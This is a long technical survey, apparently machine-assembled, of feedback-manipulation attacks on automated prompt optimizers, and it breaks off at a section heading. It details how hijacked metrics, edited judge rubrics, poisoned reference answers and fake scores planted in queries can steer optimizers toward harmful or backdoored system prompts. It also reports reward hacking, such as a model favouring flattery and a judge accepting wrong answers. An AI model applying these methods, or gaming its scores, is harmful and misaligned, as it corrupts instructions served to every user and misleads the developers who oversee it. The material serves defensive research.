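# Feedback manipulation in automated prompt optimization: corrupted scores, judges and labels

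## How a prompt optimizer learns from scores, and where the scores can be corrupted

A prompt optimizer is a program, usually driven by a language model, that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a score. The prompt is often a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every user query. The score comes from a metric, the rule or service that scores the model's outputs during optimization. Developers use these programs because rewording a prompt can change a model's performance considerably, and finding the right wording by hand takes time. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on an object-counting test from 77.8% to 91.9% by changing only the model's instructions.

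Cloud companies now offer automated prompt optimization as a service. *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) announced AWS's version on May 14, 2026, and Google Cloud and OpenAI have built their own. AWS's *How Advanced Prompt Optimization works* advises customers to define the evaluation method as precisely as possible, because the evaluation "steers the prompt optimization". This is also a security problem, because whoever controls the score can change a model's instructions without touching its weights, the numbers set during training.

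Feedback manipulation is tampering with the scores, critiques or labels that guide an optimizer. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that manipulating scores did more damage than only feeding the optimizer harmful queries.

### One round of the loop

Prompt optimization is a search. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, reduce it to producing some starting candidates, measuring them, deriving new ones, and stopping at some point. When a language model does the rewriting, a round usually goes like this:

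1. Run the current prompt on a batch of example queries.
2. Score each output with the metric.
3. Show the prompt, the outputs and the scores to an optimizer model, which may be the same model that wrote the outputs.
4. Get a rewritten prompt back.
5. Keep the rewrite or drop it, and start again.

Step 2 produces scalar feedback, a single number with no explanation. With scalar feedback alone, the optimizer model has to infer from the outputs why some scored well and others badly. Many optimizers add textual feedback, a written critique that the optimizer uses to propose edits. Step 5 is often a validation gate, where a new prompt replaces the old one only if it scores higher on set-aside examples.

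*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal formally. Each task is a pair (x, m), where x is the query and m is whatever the scorer needs to grade the result, such as a correct answer, a rubric or a set of software tests. The model produces an output y, and the metric μ gives it a score μ(y, m) between 0 and 1. The search looks for the prompt with the highest average score over the tasks. The quality of the answers enters this formula only through μ and m, so if someone tampers with either one, a search that works as designed will still move toward a different prompt.

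### A harmless example

Suppose a bicycle shop runs a support chatbot with the system prompt "You answer questions from our customers." The shop's metric is a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings and here gives scores from 0 to 1. The numbers that follow are invented.

In round one the batch holds four questions. The answer about opening hours scores 0.9, the one about a refund 0.4, the one about a late parcel 0.5 and the one about a changed address 0.6, for an average of 0.60. The optimizer model receives all four exchanges. The low-scoring answers recite the shop's policy without telling the customer what to do next, so the optimizer proposes adding the line "Finish with the next step the customer should take." On twenty set-aside questions the old prompt averages 0.61 and the new one 0.70, so the gate keeps the new line.

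In round two, the answers to four new questions score 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The lowest score is for a rambling answer about brake pads, and the optimizer model proposes adding "Answer in one sentence." This time the average on the set-aside questions falls from 0.70 to 0.66, so the gate rejects the change. The shop ends up with its original prompt plus one line. Probably nobody there read the individual scores, since the process didn't require it.

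### Four optimizers

Most of the attack experiments use one of a few systems, which differ mainly in how much feedback they pass along and how strictly they test a rewritten prompt.

TextGrad passes criticism backwards from the answer to the prompt. One model call produces criticism of the answer, a second turns it into criticism of the prompt, and a third uses that to rewrite the prompt. In their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues adopted a new prompt only when it did better than the previous one on a validation set.

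*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) describes an optimizer that gives a model, in a single call, the feedback and a record of the steps that led from the prompt to the output. In its basic step, the optimizer applies any suggested change it can extract from the reply, without first checking whether the change is an improvement.

GEPA collects a numeric score and text feedback for each output in a small batch, and a reflection model uses them to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on a separate validation set.

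*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) optimizes a skill, which is a reusable text file of instructions that an agent writes from experience and reads on later tasks. An agent here is a model that works through a task with tools. A separate optimizer model uses scored runs to propose a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements to the file. The gate accepts edits only if they raise the score, so it rejects ties. The optimizer model receives the rejected edits in later steps as examples of what not to try.

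### Suggesting and choosing

These systems use feedback to decide both what to change and which candidate to keep. *TeleTune* (2026) describes a method for improving skills from stored records of past runs, in which reflection on failures produces proposed changes and validation keeps only those that carry over to other examples.

An attacker may be able to alter the scores used for one job and not the other. In the bicycle shop's first round, for example, an attacker might want the chatbot to push an extended warranty. If they can alter only the scores on the training batch, they give 0.95 to any answer that happens to mention the warranty, and the optimizer model proposes "Mention our extended warranty." But on the unaltered set-aside scores, the new prompt averages 0.58 against the old prompt's 0.61, so the gate rejects it. If they can alter only the set-aside scores, they could easily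 get a prompt with a warranty line through the gate, but no candidate contains one yet. They have to wait for the optimizer model to propose such a line from unaltered training scores. With access to both sets of scores, they could get the line into the prompt in a single round.

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, draw the same distinction for SkillOpt. Their attack corrupts reference answers, the stored answers that decide whether an output counts as right or wrong. Corrupting the references for training tasks changes which runs count as failures, and therefore what the optimizer model reflects on. If the validation references are corrupted, a different candidate may win. The optimizer model never receives the validation references, so corrupting them cannot add a rule to the skill and can only help a rule that already exists.

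Proposing edits and selecting them are not always fully separate, though. SkillOpt's record of rejected edits includes the score drop that each one caused, so a forged validation score that gets a good edit rejected also steers later proposals away from that edit. Many set-ups don't separate the two jobs at all. Google Cloud's optimizer uses the customer's chosen metric both to evaluate the sample prompts and to find the best version of the instructions, so a compromised metric corrupts both steps. With Trace's basic step, an attacker only needs to influence the suggestion.

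A gate compares two scores produced by the metric and does not separately check whether a change is safe. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), SkillOpt ran with a judge that, on one set of tasks, counted completing a harmful objective as success. Under that judge, a harmful edit that raises the validation score can pass the gate and become part of the permanent skill file.

### Where a score can go wrong

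A developer who does not host a reward model can send outputs to an outside service and get scores back. To corrupt those scores, an attacker would need to control the service or whatever sits between it and the optimizer. Custom metrics can work in a similar way, even when the customer owns them. In Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer*, a custom metric is a small web function that receives the model's response and the reference answer and returns a score, with an optional explanation. AWS customers can also supply a scoring function. AWS asks them in *Define evaluation methods* to make it return 0.0 on an error instead of crashing, so a broken metric can produce the same scores as a batch of terrible answers. AWS runs these functions in the customer's own account, so an outsider would have to get into the account or tamper with code that the function relies on. Google Cloud's sample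 function, for instance, imports a public library for comparing texts.

An LLM judge is a language model asked to score or compare outputs, usually using a written rubric. An attacker can target the model or the rubric, and the rubric seems easier to attack because it is only text. AWS's default judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores accuracy, completeness and quality of expression from 0 to 3 and computes a weighted total. Customers can add their own rubric, which AWS merges into the judge's instructions with a weight of 0.3 to 0.6. Those instructions give the custom criteria priority over the user's own requirements when the two conflict, so someone who can edit the rubric field in a job's configuration can strongly influence the score. An attacker with no edit access may still be able to fool an unmodified judge by influencing the text it reads.

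If the judge also writes critiques, a corrupted critique can almost determine the edit. But it leaves more evidence than a corrupted score, because a person can read it and object to it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a number alone gives a reader very little to object to.

Corrupting reference answers requires less access than either. The attacker in Koh and colleagues' study only contributes tasks and answers to a dataset that somebody else uses for optimization. Such a dataset could be a shared benchmark or a scraped collection of questions. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen output (the payload) only when a chosen cue (the trigger) appears. A model can also write the reference answers. Google Cloud lets customers who are moving from one of its models to another generate them with the old model, provided its results were good. Any recurring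 flaw in the old model's answers then becomes part of the standard for the new prompt.

To corrupt human ratings, an attacker has to be a rater, control a rater's account, or persuade raters to cooperate. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* accepts Good/Bad marks, written critiques and the results of automatic graders, and asks for at least three rows of data. With a dataset close to that small, one dishonest rater could determine the result. When ratings come from the public, anyone who uses the product can be a rater. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praises the model for jailbroken responses, which its safety training should have prevented. An optimizer that takes such praise at face value would score harmful behavior highly.

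The remaining route, a fake reward attack, needs no access to any scorer. The attacker writes text in a query that looks like a score, so that the optimizer treats it as real feedback. The attacker must be able to get queries into the optimization batch and, in Zhao and colleagues' version, must have already probed the system to learn which requests tend to produce harmful answers. The attack can work because the optimizer model receives queries and scores together as text and may not distinguish between them. Any validation gate still compares scores from the real metric, so the fake score mainly affects which prompts the optimizer proposes. If the metric is a language model that reads the query, the fake score might influence it too.

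### What the attacker cannot do

Zhao and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who cannot access the model's weights, its fine-tuning pipeline or the optimizer's code. The attacker has partial control over the queries and, in some experiments, over the reward signal. They also assume that the developer is optimizing for something useful, such as helpfulness, and does not want a harmful prompt.

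Koh and colleagues restrict the attacker even further, allowing no changes to the model, the optimizer, the optimizer's prompts, the scoring code, the limit on edits or the skill file. The two sets of experiments are hard to compare directly because an attacker who can replace the score is much more powerful than one who can only put wrong answers into a dataset.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the model behaves as the attacker wants, such as answering a harmful request. To isolate the effect of optimization, Zhao and colleagues report

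ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR_T) − ASR₀,

the highest ASR reached at any of the T optimization steps minus the ASR before optimization. If a run starts at 0.10, climbs to 0.40 at step 12 and falls back to 0.15 by the end, ΔASR is 0.30. They take the maximum because no standard exists for how long to optimize, and a developer might stop at the worst moment. The choice is cautious, and it can also overstate the danger, because a developer with a good gate might never deploy the prompt from step 12.

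### Neighboring problems

In the notation above, feedback manipulation changes μ, m or the critique, while query manipulation changes x, the inputs used in optimization, and leaves the scoring unaltered. A company that tunes its prompts on customer traffic is vulnerable to query manipulation, particularly if privacy rules keep its staff from reading individual requests.

Reward hacking, which means raising a score through flaws in the metric without doing the task better, can happen without an attacker. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots in production, gives an example from training model weights. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicted thumbs-up came to favor flattery, even though the users' ratings were sincere. Ordinary label noise comes from raters' slips and mistakes in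 answer keys. Errors with no consistent direction tend to cancel out over a large batch, while an attacker's errors all push scores the same way. A consistent bias is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove an attack, since the thumbs-up bias was consistent too.

Prompt injection at run time plants instructions in content that a deployed model reads, such as an email or a web page. It affects the current task but does not change the system prompt. Feedback manipulation happens earlier, and its effects last longer because it alters the system prompt, which then applies to every user.

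The fake reward attack is hard to place in these categories. It changes only the queries and leaves the real scores intact, so it is technically query manipulation, and Zhao and colleagues list queries as the channel it modifies. But the attack, which they based on prompt injection, works only because the optimizer treats the planted text as a score. They present it as a form of feedback poisoning, which seems the better category given its effect.

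## What theory says about learning from, and auditing, a corrupted score

Researchers studied corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning years before cloud companies sold prompt optimization as a service. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that picks actions to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn if its rewards may be wrong.

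### The no-free-lunch theorem

In their model the agent moves between states. Every state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. The agent receives only an observed reward R̂(s), and a corruption function C turns the true reward into the observed one:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In a state where nothing is wrong, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C_s turns every true reward into 1 in that state. The robot then gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower. The definition doesn't depend on why the reward is wrong, so it covers a hijacked metric as well as a broken sensor.

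The measure of failure is regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knows exactly which world it is in. An agent's worst-case regret, Reg(π), is its regret in whichever possible world suits it least. Suppose that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Then for every agent π,

Reg(π) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′),

where the maximum runs over all agents π′. In other words, the cleverest learning method can at best halve the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent.

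The proof pairs every world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is changed so that the observed rewards stay the same. Since the agent receives the same observations, it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest true reward totals any agent could collect in the original world. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror world the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G), or G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

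The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 and another 0.2. These scores are equally consistent with an uncorrupted metric, where the first prompt is far better, and with a metric that an attacker has inverted, where the second is far better. More scores from the same metric don't help, because they would be the same in either case.

Everitt and colleagues did not find their result surprising, since allowing every possible corruption function removes any link between observed and true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who trusts a metric is assuming something about how it can fail, and that the metric's own scores cannot confirm that assumption.

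### What lets an agent escape

Assuming that most rewards are uncorrupted is not enough by itself to prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues formalized this assumption by letting at most q states be corrupt. They then constructed environments with no more than two corrupt states in which an agent that maximizes observed reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. A more careful agent, which treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, can do equally badly. Both agents learn about a state only by being in it, so they never get evidence against a corrupt state's high reward.

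The agent therefore needs to learn about a state from somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from one place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. With more than 2q places, a majority vote works because at most q observations are wrong and the correct ones all agree.

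They also studied quantilisation, which needs no extra data. The agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of taking the state with the highest. If high rewards are common and corrupt states are rare, it will probably pick one that isn't corrupt. Under these conditions the average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))², where q is the number of corrupt states and |S| is the total number of states. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06.

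In prompt search, candidate prompts take the place of states, and a single metric usually scores all of them. An attacker who controls that metric can change any candidate's score, so assuming at most q corrupt states is of little use. It makes more sense to limit the number of corrupt scorers. One trusted scorer then corresponds to the theorem's safe state, and three scorers satisfy the "more than 2q" condition if at most one is corrupt.

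Quantilisation carries over less well to prompt optimization. An optimizer derives new candidates from old ones that scored highly, so if a corrupt metric favors the bicycle shop's warranty line, most of the high-scoring candidates may soon contain it. A random pick from them would then probably contain it too.

Prompt optimizers have one advantage over the agents in the theorem, which don't know which rewards are plausible. A language model has learned a good deal about what a helpful answer looks like, and the developer usually describes the goal to it in words. This is the kind of extra information the theorem implies is needed, and an optimizer model might use it to discount absurd scores, though experiments would have to test whether it does.

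### How far measured and real performance can separate

The theorem covers worst cases only. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, offers a way to reason about a particular prompt. Let π be a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a system gives each possible output to each query. A prompt determines a policy, and changing the prompt changes it. J(π) is the average true reward of the outputs and Ĵ(π) is the average score from the metric. The gap between them is

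g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

A prompt that scores 0.80 and deserves 0.65 has a gap of 0.15. An honest metric can have a gap too, so Wahi compares the gap after optimization with the gap of the original policy π₀:

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2).

Here d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one. This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical. M is the width of the range that contains the metric's errors. If the metric is never off by more than 0.1 in either direction, M is 0.2. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the metric can be off by as much as 1 in either direction, M is 2.

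The proof first shows that moving probability from some outputs to others can change the average error by at most M times the amount moved. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to bound that amount by √(d/2). For M = 2 and d = 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.2. With the same M, once d reaches 2 the bound reaches 2, the largest change possible, so it no longer rules anything out.

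Wahi cautions that the bound does not guarantee improvement on the task. If the metric is hijacked, the bound can't even confirm an improvement. The same two steps show that the measured gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most √(d/2), so unless M is below 1, the error the bound allows is at least as large as any measured gain. M can be below 1 for an uncorrupted metric with small errors, but an attacker who can set any score can make M as large as 2.

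A prompt that changes behavior less is not necessarily safer. Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible outputs. All three have a true reward of 0, but the metric wrongly gives the second a score of 1. The gap between the expected score and the expected true reward therefore equals the probability of the second output.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | Distance d | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
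| Original | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Small change | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The large change moves probability away from the metric's mistake, while the small change moves it toward the mistake. Both changes satisfy the bound, which limits how much the gap can change but not in which direction.

A second calculation, with five outputs, compares flexible optimization with a restricted method that stands in for prompting. When the metric overrated rare, poor outputs, the restricted method ended with a true reward of 0.60, while picking the highest-scoring of many samples drove the true reward toward 0.10. But when the metric overrated an output that was already common, the restricted method also did badly. Its score rose to 0.87 while its true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04. These are exact calculations on made-up distributions,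 so they prove what can happen, but not how often it happens with real prompts.

A cap on edits, like SkillOpt's, limits changes to the prompt's text, but the bound needs a limit on d, which measures changes in the model's behavior. Suppose a chatbot answers in English 99.9% of the time, and adding "Answer in French" makes it answer in French 99.9% of the time. Those three words raise d to about 6.9 or more, well past the point where the bound is vacuous. Adding a page of advice that the model already follows might leave d near zero.

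Wahi adds that a single edit can replace a large block of text, and that a limit per round does not stop small edits from accumulating. He still recommends edit limits because a short patch is easier to review, but he recommends also measuring how behavior changes on a separate set of queries.

### Why a number is hard to audit

Zhao and colleagues' point that a bare number gives a reader little to object to expands into an argument with four premises:

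1. A score carries no reasons. If an answer about brake pads gets 0.5, the number is the same whether the answer rambles or an attacker marked it down.
2. An honest metric and a corrupt one can agree on nearly all ordinary items.
3. Auditors check a limited sample of ordinary items.
4. The optimizer can find and exploit the items on which the two metrics differ, even if they are rare.

If all four hold, a metric can pass its audit and still steer the optimizer toward the attacker's goal.

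The first premise is true almost by definition, but it matters less on some tasks than others. Anyone can check an arithmetic score against the right answer, but it is hard to say with confidence that a score of 0.6 for the tone of a reply to an angry customer should have been 0.7.

The second premise depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker replaces a helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, the result will contradict the honest metric on many items, and a modest audit should detect it. But a bonus of 0.1 for answers that mention the extended warranty changes only those answers' scores, and very few answers mention it before optimization.

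The number of checks the third premise requires depends on the share p of items that would reveal the tampering. The probability that n random checks miss all of these items is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 100 checks miss the tampering about 37% of the time and 300 checks about 5% of the time. If p is 0.1%, reducing the risk to 5% takes about 3,000 checks.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every false score they check, an optimistic assumption for the tasks whose scores are most opaque. An auditor who recognizes only half of the false scores would detect none about 22% of the time after 300 checks at p = 1%.

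Wahi makes the fourth premise plausible. A judge may agree better with reference labels on ordinary examples and still make a small class of exploitable mistakes, too rare to affect the agreement figure much but common in the outputs of an optimized system. This suggests auditing after optimization. If optimization has put the warranty line into the prompt and 30% of answers now mention the warranty, ten random answers would all lack it only about 3% of the time. A developer can also read the optimized prompt. A backdoor is harder to catch by sampling answers, because its payload stays rare until somebody supplies the trigger.

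### How few marks can change the winner

An attacker who only wants to change which prompt wins may not need many marks. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Prompt A answers 80% of the validation items correctly and prompt B answers 74%. The attacker controls the marks on a randomly chosen share f of the items, and marks A wrong and B right on every one of them. The measured scores are then

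- A: 0.80(1 − f)
- B: 0.74(1 − f) + f

Suppose prompt A answers 80% of items correctly and prompt B answers 74%, and a fraction f of the items is corrupted so that A is always marked wrong and B is always marked right. If both prompts keep their accuracy on the remaining items, B scores higher once f exceeds 0.06/1.06, or about 5.7%. Out of 1,000 items, corrupting 57 is enough, giving A a score of roughly 75.4% and B roughly 75.5%. Experimenters have also changed the winner by poisoning validation answers.

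An attacker who knows how both prompts answered needs fewer items. If the attacker picks only items that A got right and B got wrong, and reverses both marks, each item changes the difference in correct answers by two, so 31 of the 1,000 items are enough.

In general, an attacker who can't choose the items must control a share Δ/(1 + Δ) of the marks to overturn A's lead, where Δ is the true size of that lead. This makes optimizers that proceed by small steps vulnerable, since controlling about 1% of the marks is enough to overturn a one-point lead. Large leads are safer partly because overturning them leaves more evidence. In the first example, A had answered about 46 of the 57 items correctly, so at least 46 marks are false, and 65 random checks by a competent auditor would miss them all only about 5% of the time. With a one-point lead, around eight false marks could be enough, and the same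 number of checks would miss them all about 59% of the time.

### Rescoring a sample with a trusted metric

The most direct reply to the opacity argument is to rescore some outputs with a metric the attacker doesn't control. That metric serves as the safe observer in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. They mention a form of reinforcement learning in which a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, and expect it to handle corrupted sensors well because the person can do this from a safe place.

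*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* illustrates what rescoring can reveal. In this 2026 study, small models trained on school math problems with an LLM judge that had no access to the reference answers. The judge accepted a growing share of the answers, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell. A developer with only the judge's verdicts would have seen what looked like steady progress. The study trained weights and had no attacker, but comparison with known answers would work the same way in prompt optimization.

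How much rescoring a developer needs depends on how they use the new scores. To confirm from average scores alone that A beats B by six points, they would need to rescore roughly 390 items for each prompt, assuming the prompts' errors are unrelated and taking two standard errors as the test. Comparing the marks item by item takes far fewer items, as the 65 checks above suggest, because even one false mark on an arithmetic problem is hard to explain. On subjective tasks a single discrepancy is too easy to explain, so the developer has to compare averages.

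The trusted metric must also be reliable. Even an answer key can mislead, because a program has to extract the final answer from the text. In the judge-hacking study, a check of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the key had rejected found 17 extraction errors. The problem is much worse without an answer key. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two learned evaluators from different model families as possible standards of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school math and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer would have reached quite different conclusions depending on which evaluator they trusted.

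Afrin and Shihab also derived a formal guarantee, calculated from a rescored sample, that limits how much quality a developer loses by choosing the highest-scoring answer. With their 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid but useless because it allowed any loss possible on the scale. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

Rescoring can also lose its independence over time. Wahi points out that a protected evaluation set still leaks information if its results repeatedly influence which candidates a developer keeps or when the run stops. Fresh items don't restore independence if the same compromised judge scores them.

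### Flagging disagreement between metrics

Zhao and colleagues suggest running several independent metrics and flagging large discrepancies between them, but they leave this to future work. Such a check doesn't require any metric known to be uncorrupted, but it does require metrics that an attacker can't corrupt together, scores on comparable scales, and ordinary disagreement that is rare enough for tampering to stand out.

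Ordinary disagreement between judges can be very high. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) had three LLM judges evaluate the same 1,271 modified instructions for agents that operate computers. GPT-5 agreed with o4-mini on 61.0% of evaluations and with Claude 4.5 Haiku on 55.7%. o4-mini judged 92.0% of the instructions benign, while Haiku judged 32.8% benign. If an attacker tampered with 1% of 1,000 items, a pair of judges that disagrees 39% of the time anyway would produce nearly 400 flags. Even if every tampered item produced a flag, only about one flag in forty would be due to the attack.

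A developer might do better to look for changes in the pattern of disagreement. Disagreement is more suspicious when it grows during optimization or clusters on answers that mention a warranty. Reward hacking without an attacker could produce the same pattern, but the developer would want to know about that too.

The opposite failure, in which the judges agree but are all wrong, is more serious. Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all its members share. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any amount h to the true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no calculation based on the scores can distinguish the two cases. The argument has the same structure as Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds, and the remedy is similar. Detecting a shared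 error requires evidence from outside the panel or a further assumption.

Averaging judges' scores reduces only the errors that differ between judges. If Var(c) is the variance of the shared error and Var(u) the variance of each judge's own error, the average of J judges has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement between judges is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on the shared error.

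In a hypothetical example, two panels have four judges each, and every judge has a total error variance of 0.05. In the first panel, 0.04 of this variance is shared among the judges, while in the second none is. The first panel's disagreement is 0.0075, one-fifth of the second's 0.0375, but the error variance of its average score is higher, at 0.0425 compared with 0.0125.

When an optimizer picks the best of K candidates by average score, the winner's score can overstate its quality, and searching over more candidates makes this worse. Afrin and Shihab's bound on the overstatement grows with √(log K), so it is about 2.2 times higher with 32 candidates than with two.

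Real judges seem to share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items, and took the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. By a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for these nine. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items. That answer was right on 90.9% of them and wrong on the other 29, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer.

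A check that doesn't use a language model is more likely to make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining, for example, an exact verifier with a separate judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt optimizer built after a series of production failures. Its mechanical checks can reject an edit that the LLM judge has approved, but the judge cannot overrule the checks. Persuasive wording doesn't affect a mechanical check, but the check detects only what its rule covers, so an edit that pushes the warranty while keeping the correct format would pass a format check.

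### Taking the median of three scorers

A developer can also use several scorers without trying to identify a bad one. If an attacker controls one of three scorers, the median always lies between the two honest scores. With honest scores of 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can move the median only within that range, but can move the average anywhere from 0.43 to 0.77.

This is the "more than 2q" condition with q = 1, but the theorem assumes that all honest observers report exactly the true reward. Real scorers don't, and the attacker can exploit the differences between their scores. By always submitting 1 for answers that mention the warranty and 0 for the rest, the attacker gets the higher honest score for the first group and the lower one for the second. If the honest scorers typically differ by 0.1, the warranty answers gain an advantage of up to 0.1. For comparison, the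 bicycle shop's gate accepted a genuine improvement of 0.09.

With pass/fail marks, the median of three judges is a majority vote, so an attacker who controls one judge decides every item on which the other two disagree. GPT-5 and o4-mini disagreed on 39% of the evaluations described above. An attacker controlling a third judge would have decided all of those, far more than the 5.7% of marks that changed the winner in the selection example. On tasks with clear answers, honest judges should disagree less often, and the median should protect much better.

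The median fails completely if two of the three scorers are wrong in the same way. The attacker may not have to break into two services to cause this. Three scorers that use the same reference answers are all exposed to one poisoned dataset, and three services may run on the same underlying model. Text in an answer that fools one LLM judge may also fool the others. The median's protection therefore depends on how many separate things an attacker would have to corrupt, which may be smaller than the number of scorers suggests.

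Combining the votes more cleverly doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Kohli tried established methods that weight the judges by their estimated reliability. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been more accurate than the real panel, by 22 percentage points on the main dataset. The weighting methods closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

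### Tests of optimization with several judges

Evidence is mixed on whether multiple judges help once something is optimizing against them. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. Panels of five picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and they overstated the quality of their choices less. The most elaborate rules for combining the scores did not clearly beat a plain average. Only 3% of the answers the model wrote were correct, so these differences are based on a small number of correct answers.

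In *EvoLM* (2026), which trains model weights, the trained model reached 69.3% on the study's quality measure with a single judge, but only 66.2% to 67.7% with five judges, depending on which of five methods combined their scores. The methods included averaging and majority voting. Quality probably fell because the judges used their scales differently, and averaging such scores can scramble the ranking of the answers. Adding judges to protect against an attacker may therefore reduce quality somewhat in every run without an attacker.

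*MAGE* (2026), which optimizes prompts for systems with multiple components, comes closest to prompt optimization with several judges. It argues that a fixed evaluator with a small bias can accumulate error in proportion to the number of rounds. It therefore blends the fixed evaluator with one that adapts during the run, and shrinks the fixed evaluator's weight exponentially. For example, a fixed evaluator that started with full weight and lost 10% of its remaining weight each round would have only about 12% left after 20 rounds. Relying less on the fixed evaluator could be a weakness if an attacker can influence the adaptive one.

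None of these three tests let an attacker control one of the judges. Nobody seems to have published that experiment for a prompt optimizer, so the case for defending optimizers with panels and medians still depends on the theory and on tests built for other purposes.

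## Experiments that replace or forge the optimizer's score

The simplest way to test feedback manipulation is to let the attacker control the whole score. Zhao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, compared ten optimization runs, some with genuine scores, some with a hijacked metric, and some with fake scores planted in the queries. They published the results in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The EACL version adds a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to their October 2025 preprint.

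### The set-up

The queries came from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making an illegal drug. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 100 requests to optimization and 300 to testing. TextGrad started from the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and processed ten requests per step for 50 steps, making five passes through the optimization requests. In all but one run, GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the prompt. It always chose the most likely next piece of text, which reduces randomness.

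To measure attack success rate (ASR), a classifier and simple rules marked each test answer as harmful or not. The default metric was the helpfulness score of QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that also rates correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The table gives all ten results. "Steps with rising ASR", which Zhao and colleagues call % ASR+, is the share of steps at which ASR was higher than at the step before. The last two columns show the score being optimized, at the start and averaged over the run. Small mismatches between columns come from rounding.

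| Run | ASR at start | Peak ASR | ΔASR | Steps with rising ASR | Score at start | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest helpfulness score | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Honest Beaver score | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −1.67 | 3.68 |
| Honest correctness score | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Harm score | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Harm score, Trace optimizer | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
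| Harm score, GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fake rewards, helpfulness score | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Fake rewards, correctness score | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Fake rewards, 10% HarmBench queries | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Fake rewards, highlighting defense | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

### Harmful queries with honest scores

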